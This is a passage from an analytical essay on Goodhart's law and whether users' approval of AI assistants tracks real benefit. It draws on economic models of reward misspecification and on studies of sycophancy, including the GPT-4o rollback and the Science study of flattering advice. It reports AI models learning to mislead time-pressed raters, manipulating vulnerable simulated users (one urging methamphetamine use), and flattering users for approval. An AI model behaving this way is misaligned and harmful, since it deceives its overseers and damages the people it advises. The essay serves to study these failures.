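The first condition usually holds when each attribute has diminishing returns. It fails in the example because the tenth point of approval is worth as much as the first. Suppose instead that w is 0.7 but approval above 15 counts only a quarter as much. G then rises from 10 to 12 as the assistant moves from pure substance to an even split, and falls to about 11.4 when everything goes into flattery. So a proxy that deserves most of the weight can still be worth pursuing only up to a point. The tenant is still better off with pure flattery than with pure substance, because benefit can't fall below zero and so the second condition fails too. If the assistant could keep trading benefit for approval at the same rate until its advice did real harm, G would drop below 10 once B fell below −11.

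Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also use an attribute's *sensitivity* to show which way a trade-off goes. Sensitivity is how much the goal improves when the attribute rises slightly, divided by how much of the limited resource that rise uses. In the example, the sensitivity of approval is w and that of benefit is 1 − w, which again puts the dividing line at w = 0.5.

The harm disappears if the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, because any gain in the proxy is then a gain for the person. For example, if an assistant keeps substance fixed at 8 units, putting the other 2 into approval can only help, as long as approval has some value. The person can also avoid harm by repeatedly replacing the proxy with one made of whichever attributes are currently most sensitive, provided that the robot moves slowly enough and wastes nothing. If the robot could be wasteful, it might sacrifice a great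 deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.

The published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) raise good objections to these remedies. One referee notes that holding everything constant is often undesirable in a changing world. For example, if a tree is growing and the proxy doesn't include its height, the robot has to keep cutting it back. The same referee points out that nobody can pick the most sensitive attributes without knowing the person's true goal, and anyone who knew that goal could give it to the robot instead. Another thinks the paper relies heavily on the assumption that more of every attribute is always better. That assumption does seem wrong for approval, since a user can probably be too pleased with an assistant.

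Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a harsher conclusion by a different argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They assume that nearly all possible outcomes are worthless to the designer, and that the objective she writes down contains too little information to single out the good ones. Under these conditions, a sufficiently capable system that maximises any fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, whereas random or simple behaviour is safe. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount both avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. Limiting capability also helps with the tenant's letter on the threshold form, where an approval-maximising assistant is ideal if it can move only 2 units of effort to flattery and useless if it can move all 10. But the catastrophe depends on an enormous range of possible outcomes, which an assistant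 dividing up 10 units of effort doesn't have.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

Economists had studied the same problem in employees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills that the tests covered, and preferred a fixed salary.

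Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows either side to be right. A teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which the test measures with some error, and higher-order thinking, which it does not measure at all. The sign of the best bonus for test scores depends on

V₁ − V₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

V₁ is the value to the school of slightly more effort on basic skills, and V₂ is the value of slightly more effort on thinking. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task raises the teacher's cost of further effort on the other. C₂₂ is how much extra effort on thinking raises the teacher's cost of further effort on thinking. If an hour on one task displaces an hour on the other, C₁₂ equals C₂₂. If the two tasks are also equally valuable at the margin, the expression is zero and the school should pay no bonus. If thinking is worth more, the expression is negative.

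C₁₂ can also be negative, and then the bonus should be larger than it would be if thinking didn't exist. This happens when the tasks are *complements*, which *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines as tasks where effort on one lowers the marginal cost of effort on the other. With *substitutes*, it raises that cost. Flattery and substance are substitutes in the worked example because they draw on the same 10 units. But some ways of winning approval are complements of benefit. For example, asking the tenant what she wants to achieve may please her, and her answer makes a useful letter easier to write. Rewarding approval could then improve the help, even for someone who holds the evidence view.

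Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who hires a building contractor. She can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he is careful and courteous, and the job is worth nothing to her if he puts no effort into care. This resembles the product form, where help is worth nothing without benefit. The best contract then pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk. Any bonus, however small, would make him put all his effort into speed, because he finds an hour of either kind of effort equally hard and only speed earns him extra.

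The result depends on the contractor being willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as the owner asks. An AI assistant has no such willingness unless training gives it some, and it isn't obvious what would replace a fixed wage. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot gives no weight to the person's goal.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory to AI with an assumption between these two. Their agent gives weight λ (lambda) to the reward and weight 1 − λ to the designer's real goal. For each dimension of quality that the reward covers, they define a distortion index,

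D = λ(r/w) + (1 − λ),

where r is the dimension's weight in the reward and w its weight in the goal. For a dimension that the reward misses, r is zero and D is 1 − λ, the lowest value possible. One of their examples is an assistant judged on factual accuracy and user satisfaction. The designer wants both, but raters find it hard to tell uncomfortable truths from pleasing errors, so the reward gives satisfaction too much weight. They predict that the assistant will put too much effort into satisfaction, and identify this with sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

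Say the designer gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and satisfaction 0.3, the reward swaps these weights, and λ is 0.5. D is then about 1.67 for satisfaction and 0.71 for accuracy. Suppose quality also has diminishing returns, growing with the square root of effort. With 10 units of effort available, the designer would want about 8.4 put into accuracy and 1.6 into satisfaction, but the assistant will put 5 into each. The designer's goal falls about 7 per cent short of its best value. Misplaced weights do much less damage here than in the tenant's letter, because diminishing returns stop the assistant from abandoning accuracy. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) includes a similar limit. Its agent divides a fixed capacity between useful services and a task that only raises a proxy score, and each further unit of apparent achievement takes more capacity than the last.

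Wang and Huang say that an assistant over-invests in a covered dimension exactly when D is above 1. That can't be quite right when the budget is fixed, because a dimension with a D of 1.1 can lose effort to one with a D of 5. Over-investment depends on how a dimension's D compares with the others. They also describe the distortion as a structural result, not a bug that developers can correct. They prove that the assistant's use of effort falls short of the best conceivable one. Whether this shortfall is also a Goodhart failure depends on whether some available reward would have done better.

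### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In all these models, effort on one part displaces effort on another, but the four mechanisms of failure that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish can also arise in other ways. When the measure is approval, some mechanisms can change the value of approval itself, some affect only the record of it, and some affect benefit, the part of the goal that approval omits.

*Regressional* effects come from noise. The highest-scoring option tends to be lucky as well as good. If tired users sometimes click at random, the answer with the best ratings probably got some of them by chance. Random clicks make recorded approval less accurate but don't change the approval people felt. The parts of the goal that the proxy omits can produce the same effect. Suppose a developer chooses among ready-made answers whose charm and soundness vary independently. If w is 0.3, an answer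 with 10 more points of approval will on average be only 3 points more helpful, because it is no sounder than the rest. This disappoints a developer who expected 10, but nothing has become worse. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

*Extremal* effects arise because very high values of a measure may occur only in unusual conditions, where its ordinary relationship to the goal no longer holds. The measure may record extremes badly, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. A five-star scale has a similar problem, since it cannot record that a user liked one excellent answer much more than another. The parts of the goal that the measure omits may also change. Among ordinary letters, the ones tenants like best may well be the soundest, while the letter they like most of all is pure flattery. An extreme can also change how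 much approval contributes to the goal. A user who admires an assistant so much that she no longer judges its work still approves of it, but her approval probably adds less to being helped than it did when she was paying attention, which the formula represents as a lower w.

*Causal* effects occur when the person relying on the measure intervenes and breaks its connection with the goal. In the simplest case, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, a teacher alters pupils' marks. A developer who edited the log of ratings would be manipulating recorded approval in the same way. On the additive view, nobody can break the connection between approval itself and G, because each point of approval that counts raises G by w however it came about. But the developer can break the connection between approval and benefit. Good answers normally cause both. Once flattery supplies the approval,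 the developer can no longer use it as evidence of benefit, even if the flattery took no effort and benefit didn't fall.

*Adversarial* effects require a second party with goals of its own. The best-known kind is the cobra effect, named after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Breeding raised the count of dead cobras in a way the authorities had overlooked. In the tenant's letter, the assistant similarly uses flattery to raise approval while reducing benefit. A company that buys fake reviews corrupts only the record of approval, whereas an assistant that wears down a user's standards until she approves of anything damages approval itself, since approval obtained that way arguably doesn't count towards helping her.

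Only the extremal and adversarial effects, then, threaten the value of approval as part of the goal. The regressional and causal ones affect the record of approval or the parts of the goal that approval leaves out. A more accurate record would reduce recording errors but would not help the tenant, because the example already assumes that the assistant knows exactly how much she approves.

### Strong, weak or benign?

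Take the discrepancy between measure and goal as A − G, so that flattery makes it positive. The additive view then gives

A − G = (1 − w)(A − B).

In the worked example, A − B is 2p, so with w = 0.3 the discrepancy is 1.4p. Each unit of flattery raises the discrepancy by 1.4 and lowers the goal by 0.4, because the assistant takes the effort for flattery away from B.

This makes the example different from the cases that El-Mhamdi and Hoang mainly study, where the discrepancy is independent of the goal, as random clicks would be. They suggest that when noise is thick-tailed (occasionally extreme), a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.9 is safe only for rejecting roughly the worse half of the options, and that safely picking the top 1 per cent would take a correlation of 0.99995. In the tenant's letter example, there are no thick tails, since approval can't exceed 20 and nothing happens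 by chance. The failure comes entirely from the dependence between the discrepancy and the goal.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* allows for dependence. It considers all the outcomes in which the measure M exceeds some level m, takes the average of the goal G over them, and asks what happens to that average as m rises. If M and G both follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, the average of G grows roughly as

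m × Cov(G, M) / Var(M),

where Cov(G, M) is the covariance, which is positive when goal and measure tend to rise together, and Var(M) is the variance, or spread, of the measure. The paper concludes that the result in this case is benign with or without dependence, because the goal keeps rising.

That conclusion depends on the goal varying more than the discrepancy. In the tenant's letter, the discrepancy varies 3.5 times as much as the goal (1.4 against 0.4). The covariance is negative, and the fraction in the formula is −0.4, which matches the 4 points of help the tenant loses for 10 points of approval. The paper's second case is more like the tenant's letter. In that case, the discrepancy has a thick tail and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest, and pushing the measure up drives the goal towards zero.

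We can classify the letter by assuming that every split of the 10 units is equally likely, then raising the approval we require until only the all-flattery letter remains. The paper calls the result *strong* if the goal goes to its minimum and *weak* if the goal only stays below its maximum. On the evidence view and both forms of the condition view, G goes to its minimum of 0, so the result is strong. It is also strong on the additive view with w = 0.3, where G goes to 6, the lowest value that any split gives. With w = 0.7, G goes to its maximum of 14 and approval remains a perfect guide to it, so Goodhart's law doesn't apply.

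The benign form never appears while the assistant is trading substance for flattery, but it does appear when a developer chooses among ready-made answers whose approval and benefit are independent and normally distributed. On the additive view, choosing more strictly for approval then raises G without limit, even with w = 0.3. The answers that remain have nearly the same approval and differ mainly in benefit, so approval becomes an increasingly poor guide to which of them is most helpful. The same goal and measure can therefore give a strong result or a benign one, depending on whether pursuing approval takes effort away from substance.

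"Strong" also doesn't mean that the loss is large. Suppose the comparison includes assistants that use only some of their 10 units. An assistant that does nothing gives a G of 0, so with w = 0.3 the all-flattery letter is no longer the worst outcome. The result changes from strong to weak, even though the tenant still gets 6 instead of a possible 10.

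## Does users' approval of AI systems track how well they are helped?

In the example of the tenant's letter, flattery wins approval twice as fast as good advice, but that rate is an assumption. Finding out what real users approve of requires measuring both how much they liked the help and how well they did by some other standard.

When a user's approval doesn't match how well she was helped, she may be wrong about the benefit, like the tenant whose letter cites an invented court case. Or she may get something she wants, such as encouragement, but lose something more important in exchange. Telling her the facts would end her approval in the first case, but in the second she might still enjoy the encouragement. On the additive view, that encouragement counts as a benefit, and the question is whether it was worth what she gave up.

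### When raters can't check the answer

Training on approval made assistants more useful at first. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained the company's language model, GPT-3, on the preferences of hired raters. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should stick to the text supplied, GPT-3 invented information 41 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the trained version. A rater who has the original text can catch an invented fact in a summary, so approval tracked accuracy.

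In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied harder cases. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge either a model's answers to questions about a long passage or programs it had written. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made the model better at convincing these people that it was right, but did not make it right more often. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on the reading questions and 18.3 per cent on the programs. The model's faulty programs also became harder to read, and they passed the simple tests that people had time to write.

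Someone who wants a working program may approve of a broken one because she thinks it works. She will change her mind when it crashes, so her approval was not informed.

In the same year, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models directly on feedback from simulated users, most of whom did not reward harmful answers (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Even when only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. In one exchange, a model told a simulated user who was recovering from addiction to take methamphetamine. A developer who looked only at average ratings in such a case would miss this harm, because approval would still track benefit for 98 users in 100.

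### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and gave users more influence over its training by adding a reward signal built from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Before the update, GPT-4o already learned from several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company considers when it chooses them: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for how models should behave, and whether users like them. So users' approval was part of the goal even before the new signal was added.

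Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their clicks, choices and usage with other people's. Those users seemed to like the model. Some of the company's expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, so the company had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' reaction, and it decided to release the model based on the users' reaction.

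The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. The model flattered people and was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but did harm in combination. Together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In the terms of Wang and Huang's model, the reward gave more weight to being liked than the goal did. OpenAI gave no figures for how much more users liked the new model or how much each change contributed, so the episode is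 weak evidence about thumbs-up data alone. OpenAI still describes the data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

Someone who holds the evidence view can say that the clicks were bad evidence and OpenAI trusted them too much. On the additive view, users who enjoyed the flattery gained something, but a person whose assistant encourages her to act on her anger can lose far more than a pleasant conversation is worth. On the condition view, users' approval would let any benefit count as help, but it would not make up for a benefit that had shrunk or turned into harm. All three views support the rollback if the new answers were worse for people, which OpenAI asserts but did not measure.

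Users' clicks had favoured the model in a small test, but user feedback within days of the full release was among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. One likely reason is that users in the test were rating single answers, and a single compliment is pleasant, while someone who has received many compliments over a few days can see that they mean nothing. If so, approval did track benefit once people had seen enough of the model to judge it.

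### Advice about quarrels

The best evidence on flattery comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 AI models took the user's side. They used 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, 6,560 statements about doing something harmful or dishonest, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

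On average, the models endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did. They sided with the poster in 51 per cent of the Reddit cases and with the user in 47 per cent of the harmful ones. These rates exclude answers that neither endorsed nor criticised the action. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers to requests for advice clearly endorsed or criticised it, so the models are often more guarded about people's conduct than the 49 per cent figure suggests.

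The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dilemma from the forum, then read a reply that endorsed or criticised what they had done. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI over eight turns. Every outcome was a rating on a seven-point scale.

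| Experiment by Cheng and colleagues | Judged themselves more "in the right" by | Less willing to repair the conflict by | Rated the flattering reply better by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like reply (804 people) | 62% | 28% | 0.64 points |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | 43% | 21% | 0.90 points |
| Own past conflict, live chat (800 people) | 25% | 10% | 0.46 points |

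The differences in the last column mean that participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher. They also trusted the flattering AI more, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. So a developer that used these ratings as a reward would train its assistant to make people less willing to apologise.

Some of the extra approval seems to rest on a mistake. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when the models were only repeating the participants' own views. In the experiment that varied the label, people who thought the adviser more objective were also more strongly influenced. Someone who asks for an outside opinion and gets her own back hasn't received what she wanted, and would probably rate the reply lower if she knew. Researchers could test how much of the 9 to 15 per cent was informed approval by explaining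 to participants how the reply was produced and asking them to rate it again.

Ratings depended partly on who people believed had written a reply. Participants rated the quality of the same AI-written replies about 0.64 points higher when researchers told them that a person had written them, but the label did not change how much the replies affected their judgement of the quarrel. The label also gave them no actual attention from another person, which someone who holds the additive view might consider worth having for its own sake.

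It is less clear whether users lose anything by becoming less willing to repair a conflict. An apology benefits the person who receives it, and a user might want help winning an argument rather than ending it. In the imagined dilemmas, a crowd had already decided that the participant's character was in the wrong, so it is reasonable to count unwillingness to apologise as a bad result. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault. The AI approved or disapproved according to the group the researchers had assigned the participant to, so some of those who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

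Cheng and colleagues mention two further limits. First, they mostly measured what people intended to do. The exception is an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had received criticism, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received flattery. Second, the study did not include a neutral reply. When the researchers tried one, people often read it as mild agreement. The figures therefore compare endorsement with criticism, and part of the gap may exist because criticism made people more contrite than they would have been without advice.

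In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts the study's main findings and describes sycophancy as "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference". But Meng doubts that forum votes are the right comparison, because people flatter one another too. A friend who hears about a quarrel is likely to be kinder than strangers on a forum. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's warning that making assistants less sycophantic could make them seem less empathetic and less usable, which is roughly what a defender of the additive view would say.

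In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that the right comparison depends on the AI's role, and add that users often treat one system as adviser, editor and neutral outsider at once. They chose strangers with no stake in the quarrel for the comparison because people often regard AI as neutral. Online workers gave similar results. They say it is an open question whether close friends would have agreed with the AI more often. A friendly tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so an assistant could presumably disagree with users and still keep the warmth that Meng wants to protect.

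### What people get from being agreed with

Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that she worried people would lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations. A single conversation can't show whether that happens, but she and others have since run longer experiments, which include the neutral AI that the *Science* study lacked. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. The neutral AI gave several perspectives without taking a side, and a second pass removed any validating language.

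In one study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI and then rated the support they had received. Participants rated the sycophantic AI 0.54 standard deviations higher on emotional support and 0.73 higher on esteem, meaning recognition of the person's strengths. Their ratings of practical information and new perspectives did not differ significantly between the two AIs.

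In another study, 500 people had short conversations with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was the most popular, with 54.6 per cent choosing it. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than anyone else to say that it gave the most useful advice, and people who picked the challenging AI more often called its advice the most objective. This is much less like a mistake than the approval in Wen's experiments, because these people had tried the alternatives and could describe quite accurately what they enjoyed about the one they chose.

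To find out what harm sycophancy does, Ibrahim and colleagues had people talk to one of the three AIs twelve times over three weeks, and compared them with people who had no AI. The study began with 1,364 participants. The researchers chose topics involving doubtful decisions, such as refusing to help somebody or neglecting sleep, where uncritical agreement could easily do harm. Participants with the sycophantic AI felt more understood by it, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. They became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to their friends and family.

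The harm the researchers found was small. Satisfaction with real-life social contact averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups spent equal amounts of time with other people. The sycophantic AI did no more or less for general emotional well-being than the other two AIs, and it made no measurable difference to participants' intellectual humility. A separate experiment with 1,099 people tested whether one conversation about a conflict made them blame the other person more or see less of that person's side, and found no such effect compared with the neutral AI. This doesn't contradict the *Science* study, which measured other things, but it suggests that some of the gap in that study came from the criticism, not the flattery.

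On the evidence view, users overrated these conversations, because they called them more helpful without getting better information or any lasting gain. But if feeling understood is itself a benefit, then even on this view the sycophantic AI helped them somewhat. On the additive view, users got a good deal of something they wanted, but came to think slightly less of their friends' company. Whether the gain outweighs the loss is unclear, and three weeks may be too short to see the full loss.

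Participants with the sycophantic AI also reported stronger intentions to follow its advice, which matters on the condition view. If advice helps only when somebody accepts it, being agreeable has some value, as two units of flattery did in the threshold version of the tenant's letter. But the advice these participants were readier to follow was also more self-centred and less considerate of other people than the other AIs' advice. Approval made people more likely to use the advice, but the assistant had gained that approval partly by giving worse advice.

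### Programmers who thought they were faster

It is hard to tell how wrong people are about their feelings and friendships, because these are hard to measure. A programmer's claim that AI saved her time is easier to check, because researchers can time her work.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran such a check in the first half of 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on the large, public software projects in the study. The developers listed 246 real tasks, each taking about two hours, and the researchers decided at random whether to allow AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic models that newer ones have long since replaced.

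The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took them 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. After a two-hour task with AI, a typical developer would think she had saved half an hour, when she had lost about 19 minutes.

With only 16 people, the estimate is rough, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent longer. The researchers list conditions that probably made AI less useful than it would be elsewhere: the developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects were huge, and the standard for accepting code was high. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor, and the programmer Simon Willison suspects in a blog post that learning to use the tools takes longer than people expect. Nate Rush, one of the paper's lead authors, replied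 that earlier studies had found speed-ups among people with no more experience than these developers.

The developers didn't notice the slowdown, though they judged other aspects of their work fairly well. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They rejected more than half of the code that Cursor offered them. They also said that AI helped most with unfamiliar work, and the slowdown was indeed greater on familiar tasks. So their approval tracked benefit when they compared pieces of code or kinds of task, but not when they compared what had happened with what would have happened without AI. Nobody does the same task for the first time both ways, so they had no direct comparison to correct their impression.

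An assistant trained on some users' ratings of single answers could learn a lot from them, even though those same users would be wrong if a company asked whether its product had saved them time.

### Is preferring to work with AI a benefit?

After the trial, 69 per cent of the developers went on using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that the developers did so only because they misjudged their speed, and suggest that some accepted slower work because it was easier. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. The developers were paid $150 an hour, so they lost no money by taking longer.

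Less tiring work is a benefit even on the evidence view. The developer's preference for working with AI is then a sign that the work is easier, just as her belief that she was faster would have been a sign of speed if it had been right. On the additive view, working in a way one likes is also worth something even if it is no easier. But it isn't clear that these developers' preference was informed. A developer who wrongly believes that AI saves time hasn't chosen to spend extra time on work she prefers, in the way that someone chooses a scenic road knowing that it adds 20 minutes.

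The answer also depends on whose goal is being measured. A developer who enjoys her work more has gained something even if she works more slowly. Her employer, who is paying for finished software, has lost time and benefits from her enjoyment only if she does better work or stays longer because of it.

In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools, paying developers $50 an hour. The 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. For those ten, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time taken by 18 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. For the new recruits, it estimates a reduction of 4 per cent, and the interval again includes zero.

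METR thinks the true speed-ups are probably larger, because more developers now refuse to do half their work without AI and so never joined the study. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and one didn't finish any of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR believes AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

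Developers were just as enthusiastic about AI in 2025, when it was slowing them down, so their enthusiasm can't have been a response to the later speed-up. The benefit may since have caught up with their approval. The refusals are still somewhat better evidence than a rating, because the developers who refused gave up paid work. One of the original developers, when METR invited him or her back, wrote of being torn: "I really like using AI!" That developer could easily have learned the first trial's result, so the comment may be the closest these studies come to informed approval.

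The unfinished tasks don't support the condition view. If a developer can't bear to work without AI, a method that would be faster in theory is no use to her, but only because her dislike stops her from doing the work. If somebody paid her enough to finish the task unaided, the software would be just as good, so her approval of the method isn't part of the benefit.

Refusing to work without AI might also be a sign of lost skill. In his exchange with Willison, Rush pointed out that developers who use AI heavily may become worse at programming without it. Because the speed-up is measured against their unaided work, it would then increase even if AI had not improved. The developers would also be keener to keep the tools. Their approval would be sincere, and they would be right that they now need them. But judging whether AI had helped them would require comparing them with the programmers they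 would otherwise have become.

Survey evidence is even less conclusive. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had affected their work. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR expected such a gap because people use AI for low-value tasks that it makes quick, such as building an interactive dashboard nobody needed. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may be the best informed, or they may be giving too much weight to one small study.

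The median worker also said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR is suspicious of that figure, partly because it had to estimate the salaries and partly because the gains from faster work go mainly to employers. It would like to repeat the question with real consequences, asking people how much money they would accept to go without AI for a month and then, with some probability, actually taking AI away.

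## When is a charge of Goodhart failure justified?

Many arguments about gamed measures, like the one over whether AI helps programmers, arise because people want different things. Someone who alleges a Goodhart failure therefore has to say whose goal suffered and what that goal consists of, show which part of it got worse, and name an available alternative that would have served the goal better.

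### What the accuser has to show

Suppose the trustees of a small theatre want it to put on new plays for a local audience, and they judge its director by ticket sales. An audience is part of what they want, so ticket sales are a partly constitutive proxy. The director replaces the four new plays he used to stage each year with one popular musical and sells every seat.

The trustees have a good case against him. Their goal includes both new plays and an audience, and the new plays have gone. They would have preferred last year's programme, which filled 80 per cent of the seats and was still available. They can make this case while agreeing that a bigger audience is a good thing. But if another year of new plays would have bankrupted the theatre, the musical may have been his best choice. The trustees could then regret losing the new plays, but the loss would not be a Goodhart failure.

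People who disagree about whether a proxy has failed are often comparing its result with different alternatives. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth separates two comparisons. *Ideal proxy loss* is the value of the best possible outcome minus the value of the outcome that maximises the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is the value of the starting position minus the value of the proxy-maximising outcome. In the example of the tenant's letter, with approval given a weight of 0.3, the best letter scored 10 and the all-flattery letter scored 6, so the ideal loss is 4. If the tenant would otherwise have had no letter, which scores 0, the actual loss is −6, a gain of 6.

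A critic can find fault with almost anything by using only the ideal comparison, and a defender who uses only the actual one just has to beat the status quo. Neth also allows for the cost of finding out what one really wants and pursuing it directly, which is worthwhile only if that cost is no more than the ideal loss. If having a solicitor check the letter cost the tenant the equivalent of 5 points, she would end up with 5 and do better with the flattering letter. The charge against the assistant would still stand if it could have split its effort evenly between flattery and substance at no extra cost, because that letter scores 8.

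The charge against OpenAI's GPT-4o update nearly meets all the conditions, though OpenAI did not measure how much worse the new answers were for people.

A charge of Goodhart failure is unjustified when the measure is all that someone wants. A woman training to break the record for press-ups in an hour may neglect her running, her sleep and her friends. If the record is all she wants from her training, she has not pursued press-ups at the expense of her goal in training. Critics can still object that the goal is a poor one or that her training harms her other goals, but neither objection is a charge of Goodhart failure.

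The charge of Goodhart failure also fails against people who never had the goal. In colonial Hanoi, as John and colleagues recount, officials who had been paying for dead rats began paying one cent for each tail instead. Rats without tails soon appeared in the city, perhaps because people had left them alive to breed, and some residents farmed rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, people released the now worthless rats and the rat population surged. This was clearly a Goodhart failure for the officials, who wanted fewer rats. The rat farmers wanted money and got it, so for them the tails were a source of income and not a proxy for anything.

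### "That was the goal all along"

Saying that a measure was always the goal isn't enough to answer a charge of gaming it, because anyone caught gaming a measure could say this. The theatre director, for example, could say that full houses were always the point.

One way to judge the charge is to look at what people said and did before the dispute. If a theatre's trustees chose ticket sales because counting seats was easier than judging plays, they were knowingly using a proxy. Their founding document, the plays they turned down and the money they spent on new writers are evidence of what else they wanted. A goal that somebody first mentions after being caught deserves much less credit than one that guided earlier choices.

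Another is to ask what the person would think of raising the measure in a way that does nothing else. If the director would be ashamed to buy up the empty seats himself, he can't care only about sales. He may answer that he meant sales to real people. That is sensible, but he has now admitted that the sales figure leaves out part of the goal, and the trustees can ask whether it leaves out anything else.

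The director may honestly have wanted nothing but full houses, but he can speak only for himself. The trustees still wanted new plays, and it was their theatre. If they sincerely decide next year that they would rather run a commercial theatre, the musical will serve their new goal well, but it still failed the one they had when he staged it.

Accusers can cheat in the same way. A critic who dislikes a successful product can always say that its makers should have wanted something more, and add that to the goal. In the mathematical model that Neth examines, the true goal may depend on any number of features of the world. This is harmless in a theorem, but it lets a hostile critic add any feature to the goal. So evidence that something is part of the goal should also predate the dispute or rest on reasons that the goal's owner would accept.

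### Managers who confuse the score with the strategy

Some people who say that the measure was the goal sincerely believe it. Accounting researchers have found that managers can forget what a measure stands for and start treating it as the thing itself. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler named this *surrogation* in *Lost in Translation* (2012). In a typical case, a manager whose job is to increase customer satisfaction comes to believe that the satisfaction score *is* customer satisfaction.

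Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers tended to act as if the measure were the strategy, even when maximising the measure worked against the strategy. Tying their pay to the measure made this worse. Greed doesn't fully explain the tendency, because it continued when the researchers removed the incentive and when they changed it so that chasing the measure cost managers money. The tendency was weaker when managers' pay depended on several measures of the same strategy. In a 2013 follow-up, it was also weaker among managers who had helped to choose the strategy, though taking part in the discussion didn't seem to have the same effect.

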